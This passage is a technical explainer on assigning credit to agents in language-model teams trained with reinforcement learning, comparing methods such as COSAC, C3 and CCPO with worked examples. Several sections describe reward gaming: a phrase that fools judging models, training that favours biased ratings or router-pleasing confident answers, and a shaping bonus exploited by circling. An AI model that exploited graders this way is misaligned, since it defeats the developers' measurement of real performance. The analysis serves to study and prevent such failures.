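| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | B |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | B |

Plan B's rating is 0.4 higher and its team reward is 0.10 lower, so it has the higher combined reward when λ exceeds 0.25. Above that value, training teaches the planner to write the worse plan, and longer training makes it do so more reliably.

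No positive weight is safe for every pair of plans. If the success rates were 60% and 59% with the same ratings, plan B would win once λ exceeded 0.025. A small weight does limit the damage, though. Plan B can only win if its deficit in team reward is smaller than λ times its lead in rating. With ratings between 0 and 1, the plan with the highest total therefore costs the team at most λ in expected reward. A developer could start with a large weight while the team mostly fails and reduce it as successes become common. (In groups where every rollout fails, dividing by the group's spread cancels λ, so a small weight no longer keeps the update small.)

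If only the planner's reward includes the rating, the agents also stop sharing a goal. The planner may then gain from writing a longer plan that makes the coder's job harder. Adding the rating to every agent's reward restores a common goal, but that goal is still *J* + λ*Q* instead of *J*.

### Noise, bias and gaming

Whether the rating conflicts with the team reward depends on what kind of errors the rating contains. Suppose the developer wants the rating to estimate a plan's chance of success.

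Some ratings are noisy but unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Their errors cancel over many rollouts, so the noise slows training without changing what the planner learns. An unbiased rating can be less noisy than the team's own result. Measuring the difference between plans A and B with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 196 pass-or-fail results per plan. It would take 72 unbiased ratings per plan if the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3.

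Systematic errors don't average out over more ratings. An error that is the same for every plan is harmless, because subtracting the group mean removes it. In the example, however, the rating is 0.10 too low for plan A and 0.40 too high for plan B, perhaps because the rubric counts the edge cases a plan mentions, whether or not the coder can handle them all. With more ratings, the planner would then only learn the wrong order more reliably.

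Errors that an agent can influence are worse still, because training makes them more common. Suppose a certain phrase makes a judge accept half of all wrong answers, and 1% of an untrained model's answers contain it. The phrase adds at most half a percentage point to the judge's error rate on wrong answers, which a developer checking the judge before training could easily miss. But wrong answers with the phrase get more reward than those without it, so training makes the phrase more likely. Once every answer contains it, the judge accepts half of the wrong ones.

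One such phrase is "Let's solve this problem step by step". Cai and colleagues cite research in which judging models, including GPT-4o, accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with it.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a check makes mistakes at known rates, training can compensate for them. Cai and colleagues model a check that accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁, the false-negative rate. If *R*\* is the true score, 1 or 0, and *R̃* is the check's result, then

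$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

Solving for the true score gives their *backward correction*:

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

If a check has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted answer counts as +1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. The check accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0.

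The backward correction requires both rates, which must sum to less than 1. As their sum approaches 1, the division greatly amplifies the noise. A *forward correction* avoids this and needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the weight change for an accepted answer by ρ₁ and for a rejected answer by ρ₁ − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. The multiplier then averages 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. The average update points in the direction of the true gradient, with 70% of its length.

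To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the check rejects 60 of 100 answers, and the model rechecks 12 of those 60 and overturns 2. This implies that about 10 of the 60 rejections were mistakes. Adding the 40 accepted answers gives about 50 right answers, so the check rejected about 20% of the right answers. The estimate assumes that the check almost never accepts a wrong answer and that the second model's verdicts are reliable.

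Cai and colleagues tested this on six mathematics benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math averaged 31.6% after training with a rule-based check, 30.1% when a language model rechecked some rejections, and 33.7% when training also used the forward correction. Training directly on a language model's verdicts gave 27.0%. With three other models, the forward correction again did best and direct use of the verdicts did worst.

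The theory explains only part of this gain. If the error rates are fixed, the uncorrected gradient, which Cai and colleagues describe as biased, has the right direction on average and is only shorter. The constant ρ₀ in the first equation acts as a baseline, and the factor in front of *R*\* only rescales the update. Cai and colleagues also point out that the usual group normalisation cancels the correction completely, so they don't normalise the corrected values this way. The improvement probably comes from how the correction interacts with the rest of the training method, such as clipping large updates. In a combined reward *R* + λ*q*, a check with these error rates would act like a perfect check with a weight of 0.7λ.

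Neither formula fully corrects errors that depend on how an answer is written. Cai and colleagues show that some bias remains if reward varies with style among equally correct answers. They tested a check that rejected right answers 5% of the time in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted wrong answers 20% of the time. Uncorrected training lowered the model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. But this test was fairly mild, because even in the worst format the check accepted 55% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones, so the model could not earn more reward by getting answers wrong.

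This framework doesn't suit plan ratings well, because their mistakes are harder to count than those of a check on whether a program compiles. The only way to verify a plan's rating is to measure how often the team succeeds with the plan, which takes the rollouts that the rating was meant to save.

### Rewarding only the selected agent

A per-agent reward can mislead even if it contains no measurement error. When a router selects one of several agents' answers, rewarding only the agent that wrote it seems reasonable, because the other answers go unused. Ben-Gal and Tong call this rule *winner-take-all*.

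In their two-agent example, the router selects agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A right answer is worth 1. The table gives averages over the router's choice.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team reward | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward displaced from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
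| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent 1's contribution is the team reward minus the reward agent 2 would receive alone. When both agents are right, agent 1's contribution is zero, but it still receives 0.8. In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus the displaced reward, which is what agent 2 loses because the router usually selects agent 1.

Let *U*ᵢ be agent *i*'s expected pay under winner-take-all. Exactly one agent receives the team reward in each rollout, so the agents' expected pay adds up to *J*. The winner-take-all update for agent *i* follows the gradient of *U*ᵢ, which is

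$$\nabla_{\theta_i} U_i = \nabla_{\theta_i} J - \nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{j\neq i} U_j$$

The last term is the bias. It rewards an agent for taking pay from its competitors, whether or not the team benefits.

If the router selected agent 1 with probability 0.8 no matter what it wrote, the agent couldn't influence the displaced reward, and the bias would vanish. The bias arises when the router's choice depends on what the agents write. Suppose agent 2 is right 70% of the time and agent 1 can write in two styles. Its cautious answers are right 60% of the time, and the router selects them 50% of the time. Its confident answers are right 50% of the time, but the router selects them 80% of the time.

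Winner-take-all gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.30 for cautious answers and 0.40 for confident ones, so the agent learns to be confident. The team's average reward is 0.65 when agent 1 is cautious and 0.54 when it is confident. Shared-reward training would therefore favour caution, as would crediting agent 1 with the difference between the team's reward with and without it. The router's tendency to favour confident answers has the same effect as a biased rating, even though every reward depends on a correctly graded answer.

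Ben-Gal and Tong trained eight small simulated systems using exact gradients, and winner-take-all reward ended with worse results than shared reward in all eight. When they measured the updates of language models on school mathematics problems, however, they did not find statistically significant evidence of the bias. How much the bias matters in practice depends on how much an agent can influence the router.

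### Using a proxy without changing the goal

By the baseline lemma, a proxy doesn't bias an agent's policy gradient if it is used only as a baseline and doesn't depend on that agent's own output. A rating of the plan can therefore serve as a baseline for the coder and the reviewer, but not for the planner. If the team scores 1 with plan B, rated 0.9, the coder's advantage is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With plan A, rated 0.5, the same score gives the coder an advantage of 0.5.

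Inaccurate ratings only add noise, but they can add a lot of it. Plan B's rating is 0.4 above its true success rate. If half of the rollouts use each plan, the group's mean score is about 0.55, which would be a much better baseline for plan B than its rating.

Potential-based shaping is a way to reward progress before the task is finished. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state of a task a potential Φ, a number that can represent how promising the state is. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ earns a bonus of

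$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which the learner reduces later rewards. The bonus must use the same discount factor as the learner. Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a worse policy look best unless the task meets further conditions.

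Bonuses of other kinds had caused well-known failures. In one case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal earned a bonus for progress, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus on every lap. With potentials and no discounting, a full circle earns no net bonus, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give a short proof based on adding up the bonuses. For a run of *T* steps, the total is

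$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials between the starting and final states cancel. If the developer sets the potential of the finished task to zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, and no agent can change the starting state.

Suppose there is no discounting and the potentials are 0.7 for the task, 0.9 for the plan, 0.6 for the program and 0 for the finished work. The bonuses are then +0.2 for the planner's step, −0.3 for the coder's and −0.6 for the reviewer's. To preserve the goal, each agent's training has to count every bonus from its own step to the end. The planner's total is −0.7 whatever it writes. The coder's total is −0.9, the negative of the rating of the plan it received, so shaping gives the coder the same baseline as before.

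Giving each agent only the bonus for its own step breaks the guarantee. The planner would get its rating minus a constant, which amounts to using the proxy with λ = 1, and plan B would again get the higher reward.

MAGRPO adds up rewards to the end of the run, so properly applied shaping gives its planner no new signal, even when every rollout fails. Shaping can do more for methods that learn a separate value estimate for each action, such as Q-learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping such a learner has the same effect as starting it with different value estimates. An action that leads to a high-potential state can then look promising after one try, before the agent has succeeded.

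The potentials can also change during training, for example when the developer updates the judge. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee still holds if each bonus uses the potentials that the states had when the agent reached them. In a pipeline, the system should therefore rate each plan once and use that rating in both the planner's and the coder's bonuses. If it rates the plan again and gets a different number, the two ratings no longer cancel.

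Shaping guarantees less when several agents learn together. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) separately proved the same for games in which agents can have different rewards.

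But a team can have both good and bad equilibria, and shaping affects which one it reaches by changing what the agents try. In the coordination game of Peshkin and colleagues, settling for a safe payoff of 5 and matching letters for 10 are both equilibria. Shaping could help the team find the 10 if the potentials favour the risky branch, or keep it at 5 if they favour the safe one. Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping made better equilibria more likely in earlier applications, but this depends on having a good heuristic. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine shaping with difference rewards, which don't require the task knowledge that a good heuristic does, in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

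## Artificial teams in which each agent's true credit is known

Nobody knows how much a particular plan by a language model was really worth to its team, so researchers can't directly measure the error of a training signal there, but they can in a small simulated team. If three agents each choose between two actions, there are only eight possible combinations of actions. A researcher who sets the reward for each combination and knows how likely each agent is to take each action can calculate any agent's expected credit exactly by going through all eight. The error of a training signal is the difference between the signal and that credit.

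Simulated teams are less realistic than teams of language models. Their agents choose from a handful of labelled actions, so the same action recurs often, while a language model rarely writes the same program twice. The researcher also chooses the reward function, which may suit one method better than the others. Because the actions are only labels, agents can't misread each other's work or start training with any skill at the task. Simulated teams are useful for checking a method's mathematics and seeing how its errors change with team size, but not for predicting how well it would train agents that write text.

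### How COSAC estimates credit

Deshmukh and colleagues designed COSAC for teams whose agents act in a fixed order. It estimates the sequential version of the aristocrat utility, which is the expected team reward just after an agent acts minus the expected team reward just before.

It starts by fitting a simple model of the team reward, in which every action of every agent has its own number φ and the expected reward is their sum:

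$$\hat f(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\varphi_k(a_k)$$

To fit the numbers, COSAC turns each rollout into a row of ones and zeros. With three agents and two actions, A and B, the choices A, B, A become (1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0). If Ψ is the table of all these rows and *r* the list of rewards, ridge regression gives

$$\hat\varphi = (\Psi^{\top}\Psi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^{\top}r$$

Ridge regression fits numbers to the rewards while penalizing large ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the answer would not be unique, because adding 0.1 to both of agent 1's numbers and subtracting 0.1 from both of agent 2's leaves every sum unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect the credit, which depends only on differences between the numbers for an agent's own actions.

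Suppose the batch contains four rollouts. The team scores 1.0 with AAA, 0.4 with ABB, 0.6 with BAB and 0.4 with BBA. If λ is close to zero, the regression gives these numbers:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Action B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The sums match all four rewards. For example, ABB gives 0.3 + 0.0 + 0.1 = 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the gaps between A and B would be about 5% smaller.

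Next, COSAC estimates how an agent's action changes what later agents do. It keeps the rollout fixed through that action, resamples the later agents' actions several times from their current policies, and adds up the fitted numbers for each continuation. It then repeats this with the agent's own action resampled too. The agent's credit is the difference between the two average sums. This requires no new calls to the reward function because it uses only the policies and the fitted numbers. COSAC also reuses one agent's continuations to calculate the next agent's credit, which halves the number it has to draw.

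The numbers for earlier agents appear in both averages and cancel. What remains has two parts:

$$\hat A_k = \underbrace{\hat\varphi_k(a_k)-\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_k\mid a_{<k}]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{\le k}]-\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{<k}]\Big)}_{\text{effect on later agents}}$$

Here *a*₍<ₖ₎ stands for the actions before agent *k*, and *a*₍≤ₖ₎ includes agent *k*'s own.

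In the example, suppose agent 1 chooses A half the time. Agent 2 tends to imitate it, choosing A 75% of the time after an A and 25% after a B. Agent 3 chooses A half the time whatever it sees. If agent 1 chooses A, its number is 0.3, compared with its average of 0.2, so the direct effect is +0.1. Its choice also raises agent 2's expected number from 0.2 to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, which adds another +0.1. Agent 1's credit for choosing A is therefore +0.2.

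| Rollout | Team reward | Shared advantage | Agent 1's credit | Agent 2's credit | Agent 3's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| ABB | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| BAB | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| BBA | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

In the ABB rollout, shared-reward training penalises agent 1 for a good choice because its teammates chose badly. COSAC rewards agent 1 and assigns most of the penalty to agent 2. The three credits in each row add up to the shared advantage.

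In the example, agent 3 chose A exactly when agents 1 and 2 made the same choice. The four rewards would be the same if agent 3 contributed nothing and the team got a bonus of 0.2 whenever agents 1 and 2 matched. More rollouts could distinguish these two explanations, but a sum of per-agent numbers cannot represent a matching bonus.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that such misfits affect the credit in two ways. The direct effect comes from changes in the model's error when the agent changes its action. The other comes from the agent's influence on later agents, multiplied by the model's largest error. Both vanish if the model fits the expected reward exactly. In their upper bound on the variance, the part for the direct effect has no explicit team-size factor, but the part for later agents grows with their number.

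### Credit error in a sequential bandit

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a sequential bandit, a game in which each agent in turn sees the earlier choices and picks one of four actions, and then the agents receive a reward. They drew a random value for each action of each agent and for each pair of actions by different agents. They varied the weight of the pair values from 0 to 1, where 1 makes the pair values vary as much as the individual ones. They also varied how strongly each agent imitated the one before it.

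They compared COSAC with MAGRPO, HA-GRPO and C3. HA-GRPO is shared-reward training that reweights the rollouts to account for agents already updated in the same batch. C3 is the substitution method of Chen and colleagues.

With 16 agents, no pair values and 16 rollouts per batch, COSAC's mean squared error was 1/46 of HA-GRPO's, 1/30 of MAGRPO's and about half of C3's. COSAC's error barely changed as the team grew, while MAGRPO's and HA-GRPO's increased. HA-GRPO did worst on agents late in the order, because more of their teammates had already been updated. Pair values made COSAC less accurate, but with four agents and pair values at full weight, its error was still lower than C3's (0.92 compared with 1.76).

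These ratios need some caution because, without pair values, the reward has exactly the form COSAC assumes. Mean squared error also favours small signals. In the earlier team whose agents each add +1 or −1, the shared signal for one of 16 agents has a mean squared error of 15, while a useless signal that gave every agent zero credit would have an error of only 1. The shared signal's large error is mostly noise that averages out, so it doesn't necessarily prevent the agents from learning.

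### From accurate credit to faster learning

Deshmukh and colleagues therefore also trained teams with each method. They measured regret, the gap between the reward a team earns during training and the best it could earn, and normalised it to make games comparable. The table shows averages over five weights for the pair values and three levels of imitation, with 300 random seeds for each combination.

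| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO (team reward) | **0.116** | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| HA-GRPO | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | **0.115** | **0.107** | **0.103** | **0.102** |

With two agents, the plain team reward did best, because COSAC has only one teammate's noise to remove and adds errors of its own by fitting a model. The methods were about equal at four agents, where the difference of 0.001 is no larger than the standard error. COSAC did better with larger teams, and at ten agents its regret was 18% lower than MAGRPO's.

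That gain is modest compared with the large differences in credit error. MAGRPO's regret rose by only 8% as the team grew from two agents to ten, although in theory the variance of its signal grows in proportion to team size. Each update used 32 rollouts and training ran for many updates, so much of the noise could average out.

C3's high regret is mostly due to how the researchers set the budget. They let C3 train for 25 iterations and gave the other methods the same number of interactions with the environment. C3 uses many of its interactions to check alternatives. With two replays per agent, a team of ten needs 20 extra reward calls for every ordinary rollout, which leaves far fewer updates for the same budget. C3's credit was the second most accurate of the four, so the table shows that accurate credit can take too many interactions to compute, but it is only weak evidence against the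 credit itself.

The budget also doesn't count COSAC's continuations. In these training runs, COSAC drew 64 per agent for each rollout, or 640 for a team of ten. That takes almost no compute when an agent is a small table of probabilities. If the agents are language models, every continuation requires generating more text, which can easily take more compute than running ten unit tests. COSAC's advantage over C3 therefore matters most when scoring a result takes a lot of resources, as with a large judging model or a physical robot.

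Deshmukh and colleagues also trained a version of COSAC that ignores each agent's effect on later agents. When agents had no systematic tendency to imitate, this simpler version did as well as the full one or slightly better, because the full version's extra sampling added noise for little benefit. The full version was clearly ahead only when imitation was very strong, and the first setting where they report this had a weight on copying the previous agent's action about 22,000 times its normal value. Agents in language-model pipelines also depend heavily on earlier work, since a coder usually follows the plan it receives, but this experiment doesn't show how that dependence compares with the levels of imitation tested.

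### When a sum of contributions fails

In a game based on XOR, the logical operation that tests whether two bits differ, the matching bonus from the three-agent example is the whole reward. Two agents each choose one of four numbered actions, and agent 2 sees agent 1's choice. The team gets +1 if both numbers are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise, plus random noise.

No sum of per-agent numbers can represent this reward. Such a sum would give each agent one number for even and one for odd. The rewards for even–even and odd–odd would then have the same total as those for even–odd and odd–even, because each pair of outcomes uses all four numbers once. The actual totals are +2 and −2.

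Deshmukh and colleagues repaired the model by adding a number for each of the 16 possible pairs of actions. The regression otherwise stayed the same, and it still needed no extra reward calls. They first held the policies fixed in 200 games and fitted both models to 64 rollouts per game. On new rollouts, the plain sum explained 18% of the variation in reward and the model with pairs explained 64%. The mean squared error of agent 2's credit fell from 1.742 to 0.643. (The plain sum explained something because the agents didn't choose odd and even equally often. If agent 2 usually picks even numbers, agent 1 does better with even numbers too.)

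They then trained teams with 100 seeds and equal numbers of reward calls, both on the XOR game and on a game whose reward really was a sum:

| Method | Regret, XOR reward | Regret, additive reward |
|---|---|---|
| COSAC, sum of per-agent numbers | 0.144 | **0.160** |
| COSAC with pair terms | **0.084** | 0.183 |
| MAGRPO (team reward) | 0.104 | 0.215 |
| HA-GRPO | 0.103 | 0.215 |
| C3 | 0.274 | 0.460 |

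On the XOR game, COSAC with the wrong model did worse than the team reward. MAGRPO makes no assumption about how contributions combine, so it avoids this kind of error. C3 doesn't need such an assumption either, but it made five times as many reward calls as the other methods and could train for only 12 iterations instead of 60.

On the additive game, where the pair terms weren't needed, adding them nearly quadrupled the error of agent 2's credit, from 0.026 to 0.099, because more numbers had to be estimated from the same 64 rollouts. COSAC still beat the team reward on this game with only two agents, so the bandit's two-agent result does not hold in general.

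Larger teams make it harder to include every possible interaction. Ten agents with four actions each have 40 individual terms, 720 pair terms and 7,680 terms for groups of three. A developer would have to guess which terms matter or rely on the ridge penalty to keep the unnecessary ones small. In a software team the interactions are probably important, since a good plan helps little if the coder ignores it.

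Two simulated robot tasks are less abstract. In one, five agents each put a peg into a board, and the reward is a weighted share of correctly placed pegs. In the other, they put weights on a beam, and the reward depends on how level it is, so each placement's value depends on the others. When placements were exact, COSAC's average reward over training was 0.944 on the pegs, compared with 0.892 for MAGRPO, and 0.963 on the beam, compared with 0.950.

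When random jitter made placements on the beam inexact, COSAC still learned faster, but its final reward of 0.977 was slightly below MAGRPO's 0.980 and HA-GRPO's 0.989. Deshmukh and colleagues chose the learning rate and sampling settings to suit COSAC and used them for all methods, which may have exaggerated its lead.

### Eight routed systems with exact gradients

COSAC's experiments measure errors in credit, while Ben-Gal and Tong calculated the gradient itself, which let them separate bias from noise. In their eight small systems, three agents answer in parallel and a router selects one answer. Each system has four to six prompts, and each agent has three possible answers to each prompt. Every answer has a fixed reward of 0 or 1 and a fixed router score.

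They compared the team reward with winner-take-all and with several versions of credit by removal. Exact removal credit requires the rewards of all three answers. In practice only the selected answer gets a grade, so the system has to predict the other two rewards. Whenever it selects an answer, it can correct that answer's predicted reward by adding the prediction error divided by the probability of selecting that answer. This makes the prediction correct on average but adds a lot of noise if the probability is small.

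The table gives averages over the eight systems. Bias is relative to the length of the true gradient, and variance is relative to the team reward. The last two columns show progress on a scale from 0 (the untrained team) to 1 (the best possible team).

| Signal | Bias | Variance | Average progress during training | Progress at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.915 | 0.989 |
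| Winner-take-all | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0.815 | 0.848 |
| Exact removal credit | 0 | 0.29 | 0.965 | 0.998 |
| Estimated removal credit, noisy predictions | 0 | 0.47 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| Estimated removal credit, constant prediction | 0 | 1.49 | 0.923 | 0.987 |

Teams trained on unbiased signals all ended close to the best possible result, and those with less noisy signals generally got there sooner. Ben-Gal and Tong predicted before training that the less noisy of two correct signals would give better average progress. They compared five forms of credit with the team reward in each system, and the prediction held in 36 of the 40 comparisons. The four failures all involved signals that were about as noisy as the team reward or noisier.

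Winner-take-all ended between 0.035 and 0.307 below the team reward, depending on the system. When the researchers used steps too small for training to converge, both reached about 0.79. A short training run could therefore fail to reveal a bias that would matter in a longer one.

Estimated credit lost its advantage over the team reward when the router strongly favoured the highest-scoring answer. With such a router and noisy predictions, the variance of the estimated credit was 1.8 times that of the team reward. Exact credit remained less noisy than the team reward at every router setting tested, so the extra noise came from dividing by small probabilities in the estimate.

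Exact calculation can also reveal mistakes that would be hard to notice in a language model. In a further set of 40 small systems, Ben-Gal and Tong examined a baseline that compares answers to the same prompt. The baseline for each answer left out that answer but included the agent's other answers. This biased the gradient because training also subtracts the average signal of the other rollouts, whose baselines contain the answer that was left out, so the agent's own output gets back into its baseline. The bias had a median of 17% of the length of the true gradient and reached 2.1 times its length in the worst system. Leaving out all of the agent's answers to the prompt removes the bias.

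## Measuring credit signals on language models held fixed

A language model can write too many different plans to list, so the exact calculations that work for small simulated teams are impossible. Researchers can estimate a plan's value by having the rest of the team finish the task from it many times and averaging the rewards. They keep the models' weights fixed during these runs because a plan's value depends on the coder that follows it, and training would change the coder.

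With the language models frozen, a researcher can test a credit signal in two ways. The first is to check whether the signal ranks alternative messages in the same order as a reference computed from separate runs. The second is to compute the weight update the signal would cause, without applying it, and measure how much that update varies.

### Re-running a team from a recorded point

C3, the substitution method of Chen and colleagues, relies on a written record of each run. Their main test team has two agents, a Reasoner that plans how to solve a mathematics problem and an Actor that reads the plan and writes the solution. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. C3 assigns credit to plans in five steps:

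1. Run the team and record what each agent read and wrote.
2. Have the Reasoner write several alternative plans from exactly the same input.
3. Reset the record to the point just before the plan, insert one alternative, and have the Actor finish the task. Repeat this several times for each alternative.
4. Average the rewards for each alternative.
5. Subtract from each average the mean of the other alternatives' averages.

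With *n* alternatives and equally many continuations of each, the credit for alternative *j* is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k$$

where *Q̂* is the average reward from step 4. Suppose the Actor tries each of four plans four times and succeeds 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. The averages are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the first plan's credit is 1 − 0.33 = +0.67, and the others get +0.33, −0.33 and −0.67. On average, the credit equals the expected reward with this plan minus the expected reward with a typical plan from the same Reasoner. COSAC estimates the same quantity from a fitted model, while C3 runs the team to find out.

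C3 regenerates only what comes after the message, so two plans with four solutions each take ten messages, while eight separate runs of the team take 16. The eight rewards can also be used for both agents, because the four solutions written from one plan form a group for comparing the Actor's work.

### What the record has to contain

C3's credit is right on average only if the record holds everything that affects the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues call this condition "the trace is the state". Formally, for any inserted message *a*, the later messages *Y* and the reward *R* must have the same probabilities whether the team continues from the record or from the system's complete state:

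$$P(Y,R \mid \text{insert } a,\ \text{record}) = P(Y,R \mid \text{insert } a,\ \text{complete state})$$

The mathematics teams meet this condition by design, because a template builds each agent's prompt from the problem and the earlier messages, all of which are in the record. A system with a random component, such as a tool that returns a random sample, can also meet the condition if the re-run samples that component again, which adds noise but no bias.

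The condition fails when something outside the record influences what happens next. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file, and the system later resets to an earlier point in the text. The reset doesn't bring back the file, so the re-run tests the new message in a different situation from the original. To avoid this, developers have to log what each tool received, returned and changed, save any long-term memory, and record which agent the system chose to act next. They also have to restore all of this at each reset. Chen and colleagues advise assuming that a system has hidden state unless someone shows otherwise.

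Extra runs don't reveal a faulty reset. If the reset fails to restore a file, two sets of re-runs that both start without it would give matching but wrong results.

### How well a few re-runs rank messages

To test C3's accuracy, Chen and colleagues held a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fixed and had it write four plans for each problem. As a reference, they ran 16 fresh continuations of each plan. They measured how closely other estimates matched the reference's ranking of the plans, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

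| Estimate | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Learned critic, no runs on the tested problem | 0.29 |
| C3, 4 continuations per plan | 0.69 |
| Second reference, 16 continuations per plan | 0.73 |

The reference is itself noisy, so even a second set of 16 continuations doesn't reproduce its ranking exactly. C3 comes close to that limit with a quarter as many runs. (The last row covers slightly more problems than the others. On 75 problems that all the estimates could rank, C3 scored 0.70 and the second reference 0.76.)

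The critic is a small text encoder that reads the problem and a plan and predicts the plan's average reward. It learned from 6,400 runs on 400 other problems, and training it on two or four times as many didn't close the gap with C3. The comparison is somewhat uneven because C3 used 16 runs on every test problem and the critic used none. The critic was also a much simpler model than the one that wrote the plans, so a large language model might still judge plans better.

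Many critics receive only the agent's input, so they subtract the same number from every plan for a problem and can't affect the plans' ranking.

### Noise, depth and a limited budget

The noise in C3's credit follows a simple formula. If the system spends *B* runs on one message, divides them equally among *n* alternatives, and the reward has variance σ² when the same alternative runs repeatedly, then for a given set of alternatives

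$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B\,(n-1)}$$

For a plan that succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25. Sixteen runs divided among four such plans give a variance of 0.083, or a standard deviation of 0.29. Halving that standard deviation takes 64 runs. For a fixed number of runs, using two plans gives the least noise but allows only one comparison. Chen and colleagues checked the formula on six teams with 2 to 10 decision points (places where an agent writes a message). The measured variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance.

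This formula doesn't include the number of agents, whereas the variance of a shared reward grows with that number. But a larger team has more messages to assign credit to. If the system is limited to eight runs per task and each alternative gets one run, a team with two decision points can compare four alternatives at each. A team with four decision points can compare two at each, and a team with five or more can't compare alternatives for every message. Testing four alternatives with four continuations each, at every point in a ten-agent chain, would take 160 runs per task, although the runs for later messages are shorter.

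A longer chain can also leave less to measure. For the first message in each team, Chen and colleagues split its continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order, which they call reliability. They also estimated how much the alternatives' true values varied and how noisy an average of four continuations was.

| Team | Variance of true values | Noise variance, 4 continuations | Reliability | Continuations at which noise equals signal |
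|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 | 2 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 | 5 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 | 11 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 | 65 |

The last column, calculated from the two variances, gives the approximate number of continuations per alternative at which the noise variance falls to the variance of the true values. That number is about 65 for the ten-agent chain, mostly because the true values differ so little. The noise is only about twice that of the two-agent chain, but the variance of the true values is about 1/26 as large.

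The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and nine others then work on it, so one restatement is plausibly about as useful as another. The correct credit for equally good messages is zero, so low reliability isn't necessarily a fault in C3. Still, with only a handful of continuations, this agent's training signal would be mostly noise. These figures cover only the opening message, and a solver's message later in the same chain could matter much more.

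Reliability depends on more than the number of decision points. When the same two agents took two turns each, reliability was 0.46, compared with 0.16 for a three-agent chain with one fewer decision point.

### What deleting an agent measures

CCPO, the method of Li and colleagues, measures credit by removal instead. Suppose the Actor succeeds 80% of the time without any plan, and the Reasoner writes four equally likely plans:

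| Plan | Success rate with the plan | Compared with the Reasoner's average | Compared with no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Each number in the last column is 0.1 lower than the one in the column before. That difference is the value of having a Reasoner at all, which is negative here because the Reasoner's average plan gives 0.7 and the Actor gets 0.8 alone. The difference is the same for every plan, so both columns rank the plans in the same order. More runs would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't make it smaller.

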